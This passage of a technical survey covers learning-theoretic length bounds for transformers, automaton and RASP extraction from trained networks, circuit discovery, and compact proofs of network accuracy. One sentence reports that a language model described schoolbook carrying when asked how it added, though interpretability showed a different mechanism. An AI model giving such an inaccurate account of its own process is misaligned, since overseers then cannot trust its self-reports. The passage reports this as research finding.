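3. For multiplication, they use a repeating pattern. The string for 2·3 = 6 is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY, without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capital letters are markers. At every y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that z's and Z's are equal again. Every block must therefore contain as many z's as there are x's.
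4. They join the strings for all the small equations with a separator and require each variable to have the same value throughout.

If N(c) had a computable bound, an algorithm could compute it and run this program on every string up to that length. If the program accepted none of them, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. The algorithm would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do.

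N(c) is still finite for every c, but it grows faster than any computable function. The hardest programs of each size determine N(c), so a particular target, such as majority, may need only short examples.

The result carries over to transformers that round their activations but not their attention weights, because these compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs with the same number of layers. If a transformer also rounds its attention weights to a fixed number of bits, a weight of 1/i becomes zero once i is large enough, so the transformer can count only up to a limit and can't compute majority at every length.

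For these fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues prove a computable bound on the required length that is exponential in the network's precision, width and number of layers. They also show that the bound has to be exponential in the worst case. With p bits of precision, a one-layer network can test whether a string has at least 2^p a's. On strings shorter than 2^p symbols, it gives the same output as a network that rejects every string. At p = 32, the two networks first disagree at about 4.3 billion symbols.

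In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) found bounds for certain one- and two-layer transformers. Given two such transformers and any long string, they construct a short string that each transformer processes almost as it does the long one, mainly by preserving the proportions of the symbols that attention selects. If the transformers agree on short strings, they must then nearly agree on long ones. For one layer with p bits of precision, the bound includes the term 2^(p/γ), where γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. With 16 bits, this term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and 4.3 billion for a gap of one half. The two-layer bound applies even with unlimited precision. Its apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues' result probably arises because Izzo and colleagues assume that the functions inside the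 layers change gradually, whereas testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to require a sudden jump.

### Why a few long strings can beat many short ones

All these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to the required length. Real training uses a sample, so the number of strings matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) analyzes number and length together for fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers and no positional information.

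Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, because it cannot erase what it has already read. Henry and colleagues combine the learned network and the target into one automaton of this kind, which reaches a final state when the two disagree. If its longest chain of states has C steps, then any disagreement implies a disagreement on some string of at most C symbols, so agreement on all strings up to that length proves agreement at every length.

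But a random string of C symbols rarely goes through the whole chain. For example, if a rule accepts a string once all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred, a random 15-letter string has about a three-in-a-million chance of being accepted, while a random 75-letter string has a 92% chance. It therefore takes about 300,000 of the short strings, or 4.6 million letters, to get as many positive examples on average as one 75-letter string provides.

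The general theorem has the same form. For an alphabet of s symbols and N random training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer random strings is at most a constant divided by N·q(K), where q(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. q(K) is s^−C at K = C and at least about one half at K = sC. For s = 2 and C = 20, doubling the maximum length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings required by a factor of more than 500,000. Increasing the length further helps little. The theorem bounds only the average error, unlike the result for complete data.

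Henry and colleagues tested the predictions on ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent, keeping only runs with perfect training accuracy. To handle test strings five times as long as the training strings, networks trained on longer strings often needed far fewer examples. Targets that require a larger transformer needed longer training strings and more of them, as predicted. The size of the trained network mattered much less than the bounds suggest. The theory cannot yet give a realistic number of training strings for a particular task, because its constants depend on how many different values the number format can represent, and a 32-bit format can represent billions.

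### The ideal learner and gradient descent

The learner of Chen and colleagues is given every string of length up to N and finds the simplest rule that fits them all. With two symbols and N = 300, it would need more than 10^90 strings. The search is also impractical in general, because there is no known efficient algorithm even for finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples. Henry and colleagues instead analyse learners that fit a sample perfectly, including one that draws weights at random until they fit.

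Gradient descent does not compute the length of a program, and it may stop at a rule that fits the examples but is far from the simplest. This matters less for the impossibility result, because a learner that has no guarantee with complete data cannot gain one by seeing only a sample. But the positive results do not apply to a network trained by gradient descent unless someone shows that it found the same rule the ideal learner would have.

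*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) offers one explanation of why some expressible tasks remain hard to learn. For small one-layer transformers, Zhu and Chiang calculated the share of weight settings within fixed limits that solve a task exactly on every input of length n. They then trained these networks on inputs of length up to 51 and tested them at about ten times that length. Chance accuracy is 50%.

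| Task | Share of settings that solve it, up to a constant | Accuracy on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | does not shrink | 100% |
| Majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Return the symbol at a given position | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Parity | 0 for long inputs | not tested |

To return the symbol at position k, attention must peak exactly at k, for every k. A small error in one combination of weights shifts the peak by an amount that grows with k², so an error that is harmless at position 50 shifts the peak a hundred times as far at position 500. When Zhu and Chiang changed the design to stop this error from growing, the share shrank only as 1/n and accuracy rose to 85.1%. However, a faster-shrinking share did not always come with lower accuracy. Giving the majority network information about position made its share shrink faster, but its accuracy rose slightly, to 87.5%.

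Length bounds can also be used after training, regardless of how the learner found its rule. If a verifier knows that the target and the trained network each behave like an automaton with at most ten states, checking that they agree on all 524,287 strings of up to 18 bits is enough to prove that they agree at every length. It is difficult to establish that the network is that simple. The general bounds for fixed-precision transformers are far too large for such a check, so the verifier would first have to recover a small automaton or RASP program from the weights and prove that it matches the network.

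## Extracting a readable program from a trained network

Let P be a program extracted from a network N. Verifying N through P requires proving that P gives the specified output on every allowed input, and that N(x) = P(x) for every allowed input x. The first proof is often easy when P is short. Most extraction methods skip the second and compare N with P on a sample of inputs, so P may be correct even though N is not.

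### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. A membership question is whether the target rule accepts a particular string. An equivalence question is whether a proposed automaton matches the target rule. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

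L* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string read so far and each column for a continuation, and each entry is the answer for the string followed by the continuation. If two strings have different rows, some continuation gives them different answers, so they must lead to different states. L* assigns strings with identical rows to the same state until a counterexample separates them.

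*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with the rule that accepts strings containing an even number of a's and an even number of b's. A run can go as follows.

1. The rule accepts the empty string and rejects a and b, so L* needs a second state. The strings a and b have the same row so far and share that state. After asking about aa and ab, L* proposes an automaton with two states.
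2. This automaton accepts ba, which the rule rejects. L* adds the continuation a, which separates the string a from the string b, and proposes three states.
3. The new automaton wrongly accepts abb. L* adds the continuation b, which separates ab from b, and proposes four states.

| String read so far | Nothing more | Then a | Then b | What the state records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject | both counts even |
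| a | reject | accept | reject | only the a's odd |
| b | reject | reject | accept | only the b's odd |
| ab | reject | reject | reject | both counts odd |

The teacher now confirms that the automaton is correct. L* has queried 19 different strings, none longer than four letters, so only this confirmation guarantees that the automaton is correct on longer strings.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher for learning an automaton. Running the network on a string answers a membership question, but there is no comparable way to get the answer to an equivalence question from it. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that no algorithm can decide equivalence between general recurrent networks and one class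 of probabilistic automata.

Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the answer. They divide the network's possible hidden vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They then compare this automaton with the one L* produced. When the two classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string. If the network's output shows that L*'s automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one. The process stops when the two automata agree.

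Agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network, because the method follows only one vector from each region, and another vector in the same region might lead somewhere else. A proof would have to show that all the vectors in each region get the same verdict and that each symbol moves them all into the same next region. These are the conditions for a simulation relation, and Weiss and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work.

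When tested on networks trained on 54 random automata, the method recovered the target language exactly in 36 cases. In one other case, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The counterexamples are more trustworthy than the agreement because the network has been run on each of them. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net". In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start. Passive methods, which *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts with L*, work only from recorded runs and cannot test the network on a new string.

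### A correct grammar from an incorrect network

Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, answer equivalence questions by random sampling, which also works for transformers. They extract grammars for nested brackets, which no finite automaton can handle at every depth. At the i-th equivalence question, the method draws

n = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

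samples and accepts the proposal if it agrees with the network on all of them. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first question takes 74 samples. The chance of accepting a proposal that is wrong on more than 5% of the sampling distribution is then at most 5% over the whole run. This is a statistical bound of the same kind as the 3/n rule.

Another gap in the method Da Silva and Yovine started from was that it marked every string with unmatched brackets as rejected without running the network. From a transformer trained on balanced brackets, that method extracted exactly the right grammar, which has two rules. When Da Silva and Yovine let the learner query the transformer on unmatched strings too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries. Because the learner chose the queries, these figures don't give an error rate for unmatched strings in general, but even one acceptance would refute the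 claim that the network follows the grammar.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

An extraction method can also start from the weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate small GPT-2-style transformers into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP designed for this purpose (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026).

In such a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total at each position. The total starts as a token vector plus a position vector. An attention score is a product of two such totals, so in the first layer it expands into four terms, as (a + b)(c + d) does. One of these terms depends only on the two tokens. For an alphabet of 26 letters, it is a 26-by-26 table that shows how strongly each letter attends to each other letter. This table is much easier to read than the original weight matrices, whose coordinates have no evident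 meaning.

Like RASP, D-RASP averages values over positions and applies functions at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. It computes the averaging weights from tables of this kind. A final operation turns the variables into scores for the possible next tokens.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that the translation is exact, assuming that replacing the divisor in layer normalisation with a fixed constant has a negligible effect on the output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Because this divisor depends on the whole vector, a sum of parts can't be normalised part by part. If the constant changes the output even slightly, the theorem applies to the altered network and not to the original.

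The exact translation is far too long to read. A transformer with one layer of four attention heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every head adds a new version of each variable and splitting the feed-forward layer by input then doubles the total. By the fourth layer there are 2,000 variables, and each of the four heads compares every variable with every other, which accounts for 16 million lines.

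Two further steps shorten the program:

1. **Causal pruning** puts a gate on each connection. An optimiser then lowers a loss that combines the change in the network's output with the number of open gates. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. The same training finds the constants for layer normalisation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes whole groups of lines before it expands the rest.
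2. **Replacement by primitives** tries to substitute a simple operation from a library for each remaining table or function. The library includes "same token", "previous position" and "keep only the largest entry". A substitution stands if the program still agrees with the network often enough on sampled inputs.

Neither step comes with a proof that the outputs stay the same.

### Two extracted programs

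One task was to name the most frequent letter in a string. Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line translation shrank to the same three lines:

1. Compute each letter's share of the symbols so far.
2. Use the share as that letter's score.
3. Output the letter with the highest score.

This program is easy to prove correct, because the letter with the largest share also has the largest count. But the one-layer network got only 98.4% of strings with 101 to 150 letters right. On inputs of up to 150 letters, the program's accuracy rounds to 100%, and its output matched the network's on 99%. The program is therefore slightly more accurate than the network, and a proof about the program would certify some answers that the network doesn't give.

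Proving agreement would also be difficult. In a string of 150 letters, the two largest counts may differ by one, so their shares may differ by less than 0.7 percentage points. A verifier would have to show that the simplifications together never change the result of such a close comparison, or find the strings on which they do.

The program for brackets nested at most four deep is only a little longer. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and at each position the network must list every symbol that may come next. The first line computes the shares of a, b and the marker that begins every string. A learned function then turns the shares into scores. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues read its rule as follows:

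- a may come next if #a − #b < 4 · #start
- b may come next if #a > #b
- the string may end if #a = #b

Shares alone don't show whether a's outnumber b's by one or by four. The start marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the other shares by its share converts them to counts.

| Input so far | Share of start | Share of a | Share of b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
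| start a a b | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | a, b |
| start a a a a | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | b |
| start a a b b | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | a, end |

In the third row, the difference and four times the start marker's share are both 0.80, so another "a" would be one too many.

A short induction proves the rule correct at every length. Every valid prefix has a depth between 0 and 4. The rule allows a only below depth 4, b only above depth 0, and the end only at depth 0, so every allowed symbol keeps the string valid. The proof assumes that the prefix is already valid. After the invalid prefix "b a", the counts are equal, so the rule would let the string end. The training data contained only valid strings, so training never required the network to detect such a mistake. Checking brackets would require a program that also counts earlier violations, like the C-RASP program for the same language.

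The induction applies to the rule as people wrote it down. The second line of the extracted program is still a learned function, which the researchers interpreted from its outputs on sample inputs. The network can't match the rule on every input, because its accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 symbols was 98.3%.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They counted a decompilation as successful if some program made the same prediction as the network at every scored position in at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols.

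| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence for the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they implement short RASP programs, but weak evidence that any particular network is correct, since a 90% match allows one disagreement in ten. For two of the published programs, agreement dropped to 80% and 86% after the method substituted primitives, though each of those tasks also has another program with over 90% agreement.

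The method failed on five of the languages for which the trained network generalised, and all five failures involve layer normalisation. One of these languages is brackets of depth three, although the method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve. That failure probably reflects how that particular network used layer normalisation, since the language is no harder to describe.

Training ten networks per task from different random starting points gave less consistent results. On finding the most frequent letter, all ten yielded the same program. On counting from one number to another, only one network generalised, and it was the only one the method could decompile. On a task that interleaves three majority questions, the method decompiled two networks, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on long inputs. A readable program therefore does not show that the network has learned the task,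 and a verifier has to extract and check a program for each network separately.

### Transformers designed to become code

A designer can make the second proof much easier by restricting the network before training. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced transformers that convert directly into Python. Each variable has its own coordinates in the running total, a layout that *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) traces to the compiler Tracr. Every attention head reads particular variables and follows a matching rule, such as "find positions with the same token", and every feed-forward layer is a lookup table.

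As in the discrete graph networks, lowering the temperature during training pushes the network from mixtures towards single choices. The final code performs the same discrete operations as the final network. Whether the two agree then depends on whether the converter is correct, which someone can check once for all networks, and on the arithmetic that computes the final scores.

The agreement holds only after the network's choices become discrete. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) stopped a run on addition at a point where the soft network got 90.50% of sums completely right, but the program they extracted from it got only 14.16% right.

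Lee and colleagues also found a program that scored 100% on sampled tests but was still wrong. Its task was to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. Given seven copies of 4, it answered 6 at every position. The cause was visible in the code. The program counted seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible answers because it was never the answer in a training example.

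There are 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, few enough to test them all. A second network with the same layout failed on 42. A test of 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random would have about a 78% chance of missing all 42. Lee and colleagues then added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which were correct on every list. For these networks, exhaustive checking guarantees correctness on every list of up to seven values, and the readable code helped mainly by showing what to change in training.

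Extracting code from a network doesn't always make its algorithm understandable. A program for ranking values by frequency ran to more than 2,000 lines and had 96 learned components. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. The error came from a component that had correctly counted four 4s. Without that component, 3 would have beaten 4 for the second position by 15.894 points to 15.797, but the count lowered 3's score by 8.584 and 4's by only 1.445. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in this way but did not recover the whole ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that their learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and that training is difficult on longer inputs. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with another discrete transformer.

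### Circuits in graph networks

Researchers have extracted circuits from graph networks. A circuit is a small set of connections that produce most of the network's output. MINAR, the method that found the ten Bellman-Ford parameters among 18,240 connections, runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge length is zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. It scores each connection by multiplying the change in its signal between the two runs by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that signal, then averages the scores over nodes and graphs. It builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output, so the circuit can run as a network of its own.

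He, Jenne and colleagues ran the circuit on its own and found a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. When they removed the circuit from the network, the network's error rose to about 21,871. These errors are still averages over test graphs.

A user can also avoid needing the missing proof by deploying the circuit in place of the original network. The circuit has only ten non-zero weights, so it is simple enough to verify by multiplying them out. A user can likewise verify and deploy any extracted program. The trained network is then needed only to find the program, so whether the two agree no longer matters.

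Reading a circuit can also expose an error that tests miss. In the network trained on both Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search, the score for "reachable" was

−0.2927 · h + 2.6463,

where h is the network's internal value for the node's distance. The score is positive only when h is below about 9. Multiplying all edge lengths by 100 doesn't change which nodes are reachable, but it should push h above 9 for many of them, and the network would then call them unreachable. Its reachability accuracy on the test graphs was 100%. The extracted circuit scored 98.31%, so in this case it did not fully match the network.

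The results were less clear for a larger network trained on seven graph algorithms. MINAR found circuits that used under 1% of the network's 99,712 connections, and the circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped heavily. But only 36% of the network's test answers for depth-first search were correct, so there was no correct algorithm to extract for that task.

### How language models add

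Large language models learn addition from general training text, and researchers looking for a single procedure have found several overlapping ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path estimates that the sum is between 88 and 97, while another works out from the 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. Only 95 fits both. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account is no substitute for an extracted program.

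*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism in other models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or an operand with a certain remainder, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect usually favours the right one.

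Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, with components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a simple heuristic, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like a point going round a circle. The neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both ordinary sums and months of the year are consistent with a periodic mechanism. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found no carry variable in that model on which its answers clearly depended, so a verifier who assumed the schoolbook algorithm would have no state to match with the algorithm's carry.

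Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Even a good account of the addition mechanism would have to cover how its parts can fail together, for example when the estimate is off by more than the last digit can correct. For two-digit sums in one fixed wording, a verifier can instead run all 10,000 pairs. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10^20 pairs, which is too many to run, and none of these accounts is precise enough to replace running them.

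## Proving accuracy by way of reverse engineering

Even an incomplete account of how a network works can shorten a proof about it, as Gross and colleagues showed with their transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Each of their proofs combines a calculation C on a network's weights with a general argument that, for any network of the same design, the result of C never exceeds that network's true average accuracy. Only C has to be run again for each network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations in C.

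An explanation of the network shows where C can take shortcuts. C calculates the effect of the explained parts and assumes the unexplained parts take the values that would lower accuracy the most. Interpretability researchers more often replace the unexplained parts with zeros or averages and check that the network still works. This can overstate accuracy, because the real values may lower it more than the replacements do.

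### How the transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, and found the same mechanism in all of them. At the last position, the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. Copying a number then raises the matching answer's score about 21.7 points above the others. The last number also affects the scores directly, by about 2.5 points. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

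With these averages, 40 gets about 76% of the attention in the sequence 10, 39, 40, 37, while 39 gets about 22% and 37 about 2%. The answer 40 then leads 39 by 0.54 × 21.7, or about 12 points, far more than the direct effect could reverse. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the three 39s together get 47% of the attention and 40 gets 53%. The lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, so the network might get this sequence wrong.

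Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters little because only 7^4 = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

### Checking triples instead of sequences

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. With v possible numbers and k positions, there are v^k sequences. Each run takes roughly k·d·v multiplications, where d is the length of the network's internal vectors, so the total number of multiplications grows as v^(k+1)·k·d. In these networks, v is 64, k is 4 and d is 32.

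The mechanism allows a much cheaper proof. Let m be the largest number in a sequence and c a wrong answer, and let L be the lead of m's score over c's. Attention gives position i the weight e^(a_i)/Z, where a_i is its attention score and Z is the sum of e^(a_i) over all positions. If g(t) is the amount by which copying the number t favours m over c, and D is the direct effect of the last number, then

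L = Σ_i (e^(a_i)/Z)·g(t_i) + D.

Multiplying by Z gives

Z·L = Σ_i e^(a_i)·(g(t_i) + D).

Z is positive, so L has the same sign as this sum, to which each position adds a separate term. In the sequence [12, 50, 31, 20], the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. The sum for this sequence is halfway between the sums for [12, 50, 12, 20] and [31, 50, 31, 20]. If the network gets both of those sequences right, it also gets the original right.

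C therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these three numbers. For each choice, C tries every possible number of copies of the third number and assumes the least favourable order. Each check takes about k operations, because C has already multiplied the weights together and stored the results in tables. The total number of operations grows as v³k², so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

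The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 0.9531, compared with a true accuracy of 0.9992. The bound is lower because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever one of the sequence's simplified versions fails in the worst order. But the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

The cubic proof saves more computation as the sequence gets longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%. It guarantees at least 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

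The calculation also shows which triples passed. A user could accept the network's answer on sequences covered by those triples, where it is provably correct, and use ordinary code for the remaining 5% or so.

### Cheaper proofs with looser bounds

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 that take less computation because they avoid going through all the triples. One shortcut applies when every other number is well below the largest. A number 5 below the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention, so C can treat the network as copying it in the worst possible way, with very little loss. If another number is too close to the largest, C counts the sequence as wrong.

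Another shortcut is to find the worst case of two effects separately, but this can give a bound that is much too low. Suppose the first effect is 0 when the largest number is 50 and 10 when it is 51. The second is between 9 and 11 for 50, and between −1 and 1 for 51. Their total is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because this combines the first effect's minimum for 50 with the second's for 51. C can avoid this by first moving the second effect's average for each largest number into the first effect. The first effect is then 10 in both cases, the second varies only between −1 and 1, and the bound is 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick".

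| Proof | Growth of cost | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |

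The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the growth formulas leave out constant factors. The last column counts the numbers that a proof has to look up because no explanation covers them. Brute force uses no explanation, so it requires looking up 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, a total of 2^30 numbers.

The proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter but give looser bounds, partly because the explanation is only approximate. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

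### How small errors compound

According to the explanation, attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number. If it did not depend on the last number at all, a single pattern would describe the whole 64-by-64 table of attention scores. One pattern does describe nearly all of the table, with a strength of about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest.

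The network stores this table only as four smaller matrices, which take time to multiply together. Gross and colleagues tried to save that time by approximating each matrix with a single pattern and bounding the error in the product. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee on accuracy was useless.

For example, suppose each of the four matrices has a main pattern of strength 10 and a remainder of strength 1. If the remainders never interact with the main patterns, the error in the product is at most 1^4 = 1, compared with a main part of 10^4 = 10,000. Without information about how they interact, C must use an error bound of 11^4 − 10^4 = 4,641.

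Each additional layer multiplies the problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest that future work might analyze a typical case instead of the worst case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

### Modular addition and permutations

The transformers of Gross and colleagues have no feed-forward layer, which is usually the hardest part to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one in networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Earlier accounts had established what this layer computes by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral:

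∫ max(0, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and k is one of the network's frequencies. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. Its input weights determine the angle φ at which it samples the curve, and its output weights determine the rectangle's width.

The slope of the curve is limited, so the spacing of the angles and the widths of the rectangles are enough to bound the error for all a, b and c at once. Computing the bound takes time linear in the number of neurons. In the main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as informative. These bounds apply to the accuracy of the integral and do not show that the network computes any particular sum correctly.

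They also found that most neurons respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the Pizza's small margins when the inputs lie far apart on the circle. This explains how a network can start with the Pizza's averaged points and still produce scores that look like the Clock's.

A compact proof gave high bounds on accuracy for networks that combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the 120 permutations, or possible reorderings, of five items. Given two reorderings, a network has to output the result of applying both.

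1. It takes labels that assign each neuron a role in the explanation, and builds an idealised network that plays those roles exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once. The explanation implies that the right answer wins by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs.
3. For each pair, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
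4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the margin is 6 points and no score differs by more than 2, the right answer still leads by at least 2. Wrong labels produce a poor idealised network and a low bound, but the bound still holds.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all the pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. In one example the bound was 100%, which proves that network correct on every input. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the networks without a useful bound, they found many that did depart from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

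The same method can test competing explanations. An earlier account, in which neurons sort permutations into classes, gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Experiments that altered the networks' internal values had not revealed this weakness. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that could not work as the earlier account describes, and the results still supported that account. They caution that a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the verifier may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods.

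### Estimates instead of bounds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has since studied the typical case. It looks for mechanistic estimates of a network's accuracy, deduced from the weights but not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a rare failure that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure suggests that the conditions are independent, the estimate is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. At that rate, random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one failure. A sound proof that used only the three separate probabilities could not give an upper bound below 10^−6, because the conditions might always occur together. The estimate may be almost exactly right, but it could be too low by as much as a factor of a trillion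 if the conditions are not independent.

Mechanistic estimates also differ from test scores. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because there is no known reason for the network to behave the same way on the others.

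A lower bound on accuracy, or an estimate of it, usually does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A lower bound guarantees that every answer is correct only if it is too high to allow a single error. Four integers from 0 to 63 give 64^4 possible inputs, so the bound must be above 1 − 1/64^4. An estimate of 100% would not be enough, because the true accuracy could be slightly lower.

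ARC judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable information about a network's structure, an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, sampling 10,000 inputs gives a typical error of

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002,

so a competitive estimate should usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth at the cost of 10,000 runs.

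The other measure is surprise accounting, which tests whether an explanation is complete. It adds together how surprising the coincidences in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation, both in bits. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, and two numbers that agree to within one part in 2^11 add 11 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

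### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that it presented in January 2026, provides test cases for both measures. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second largest. The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it must output the position of the smaller one.

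ARC also wrote a version by hand that solves the task perfectly. Its neurons p and q take these values in the first step:

p = max(0, x₀) and q = max(0, −x₀).

In the second step they become

p′ = max(0, −p + q + x₁) and q′ = max(0, p − q − x₁).

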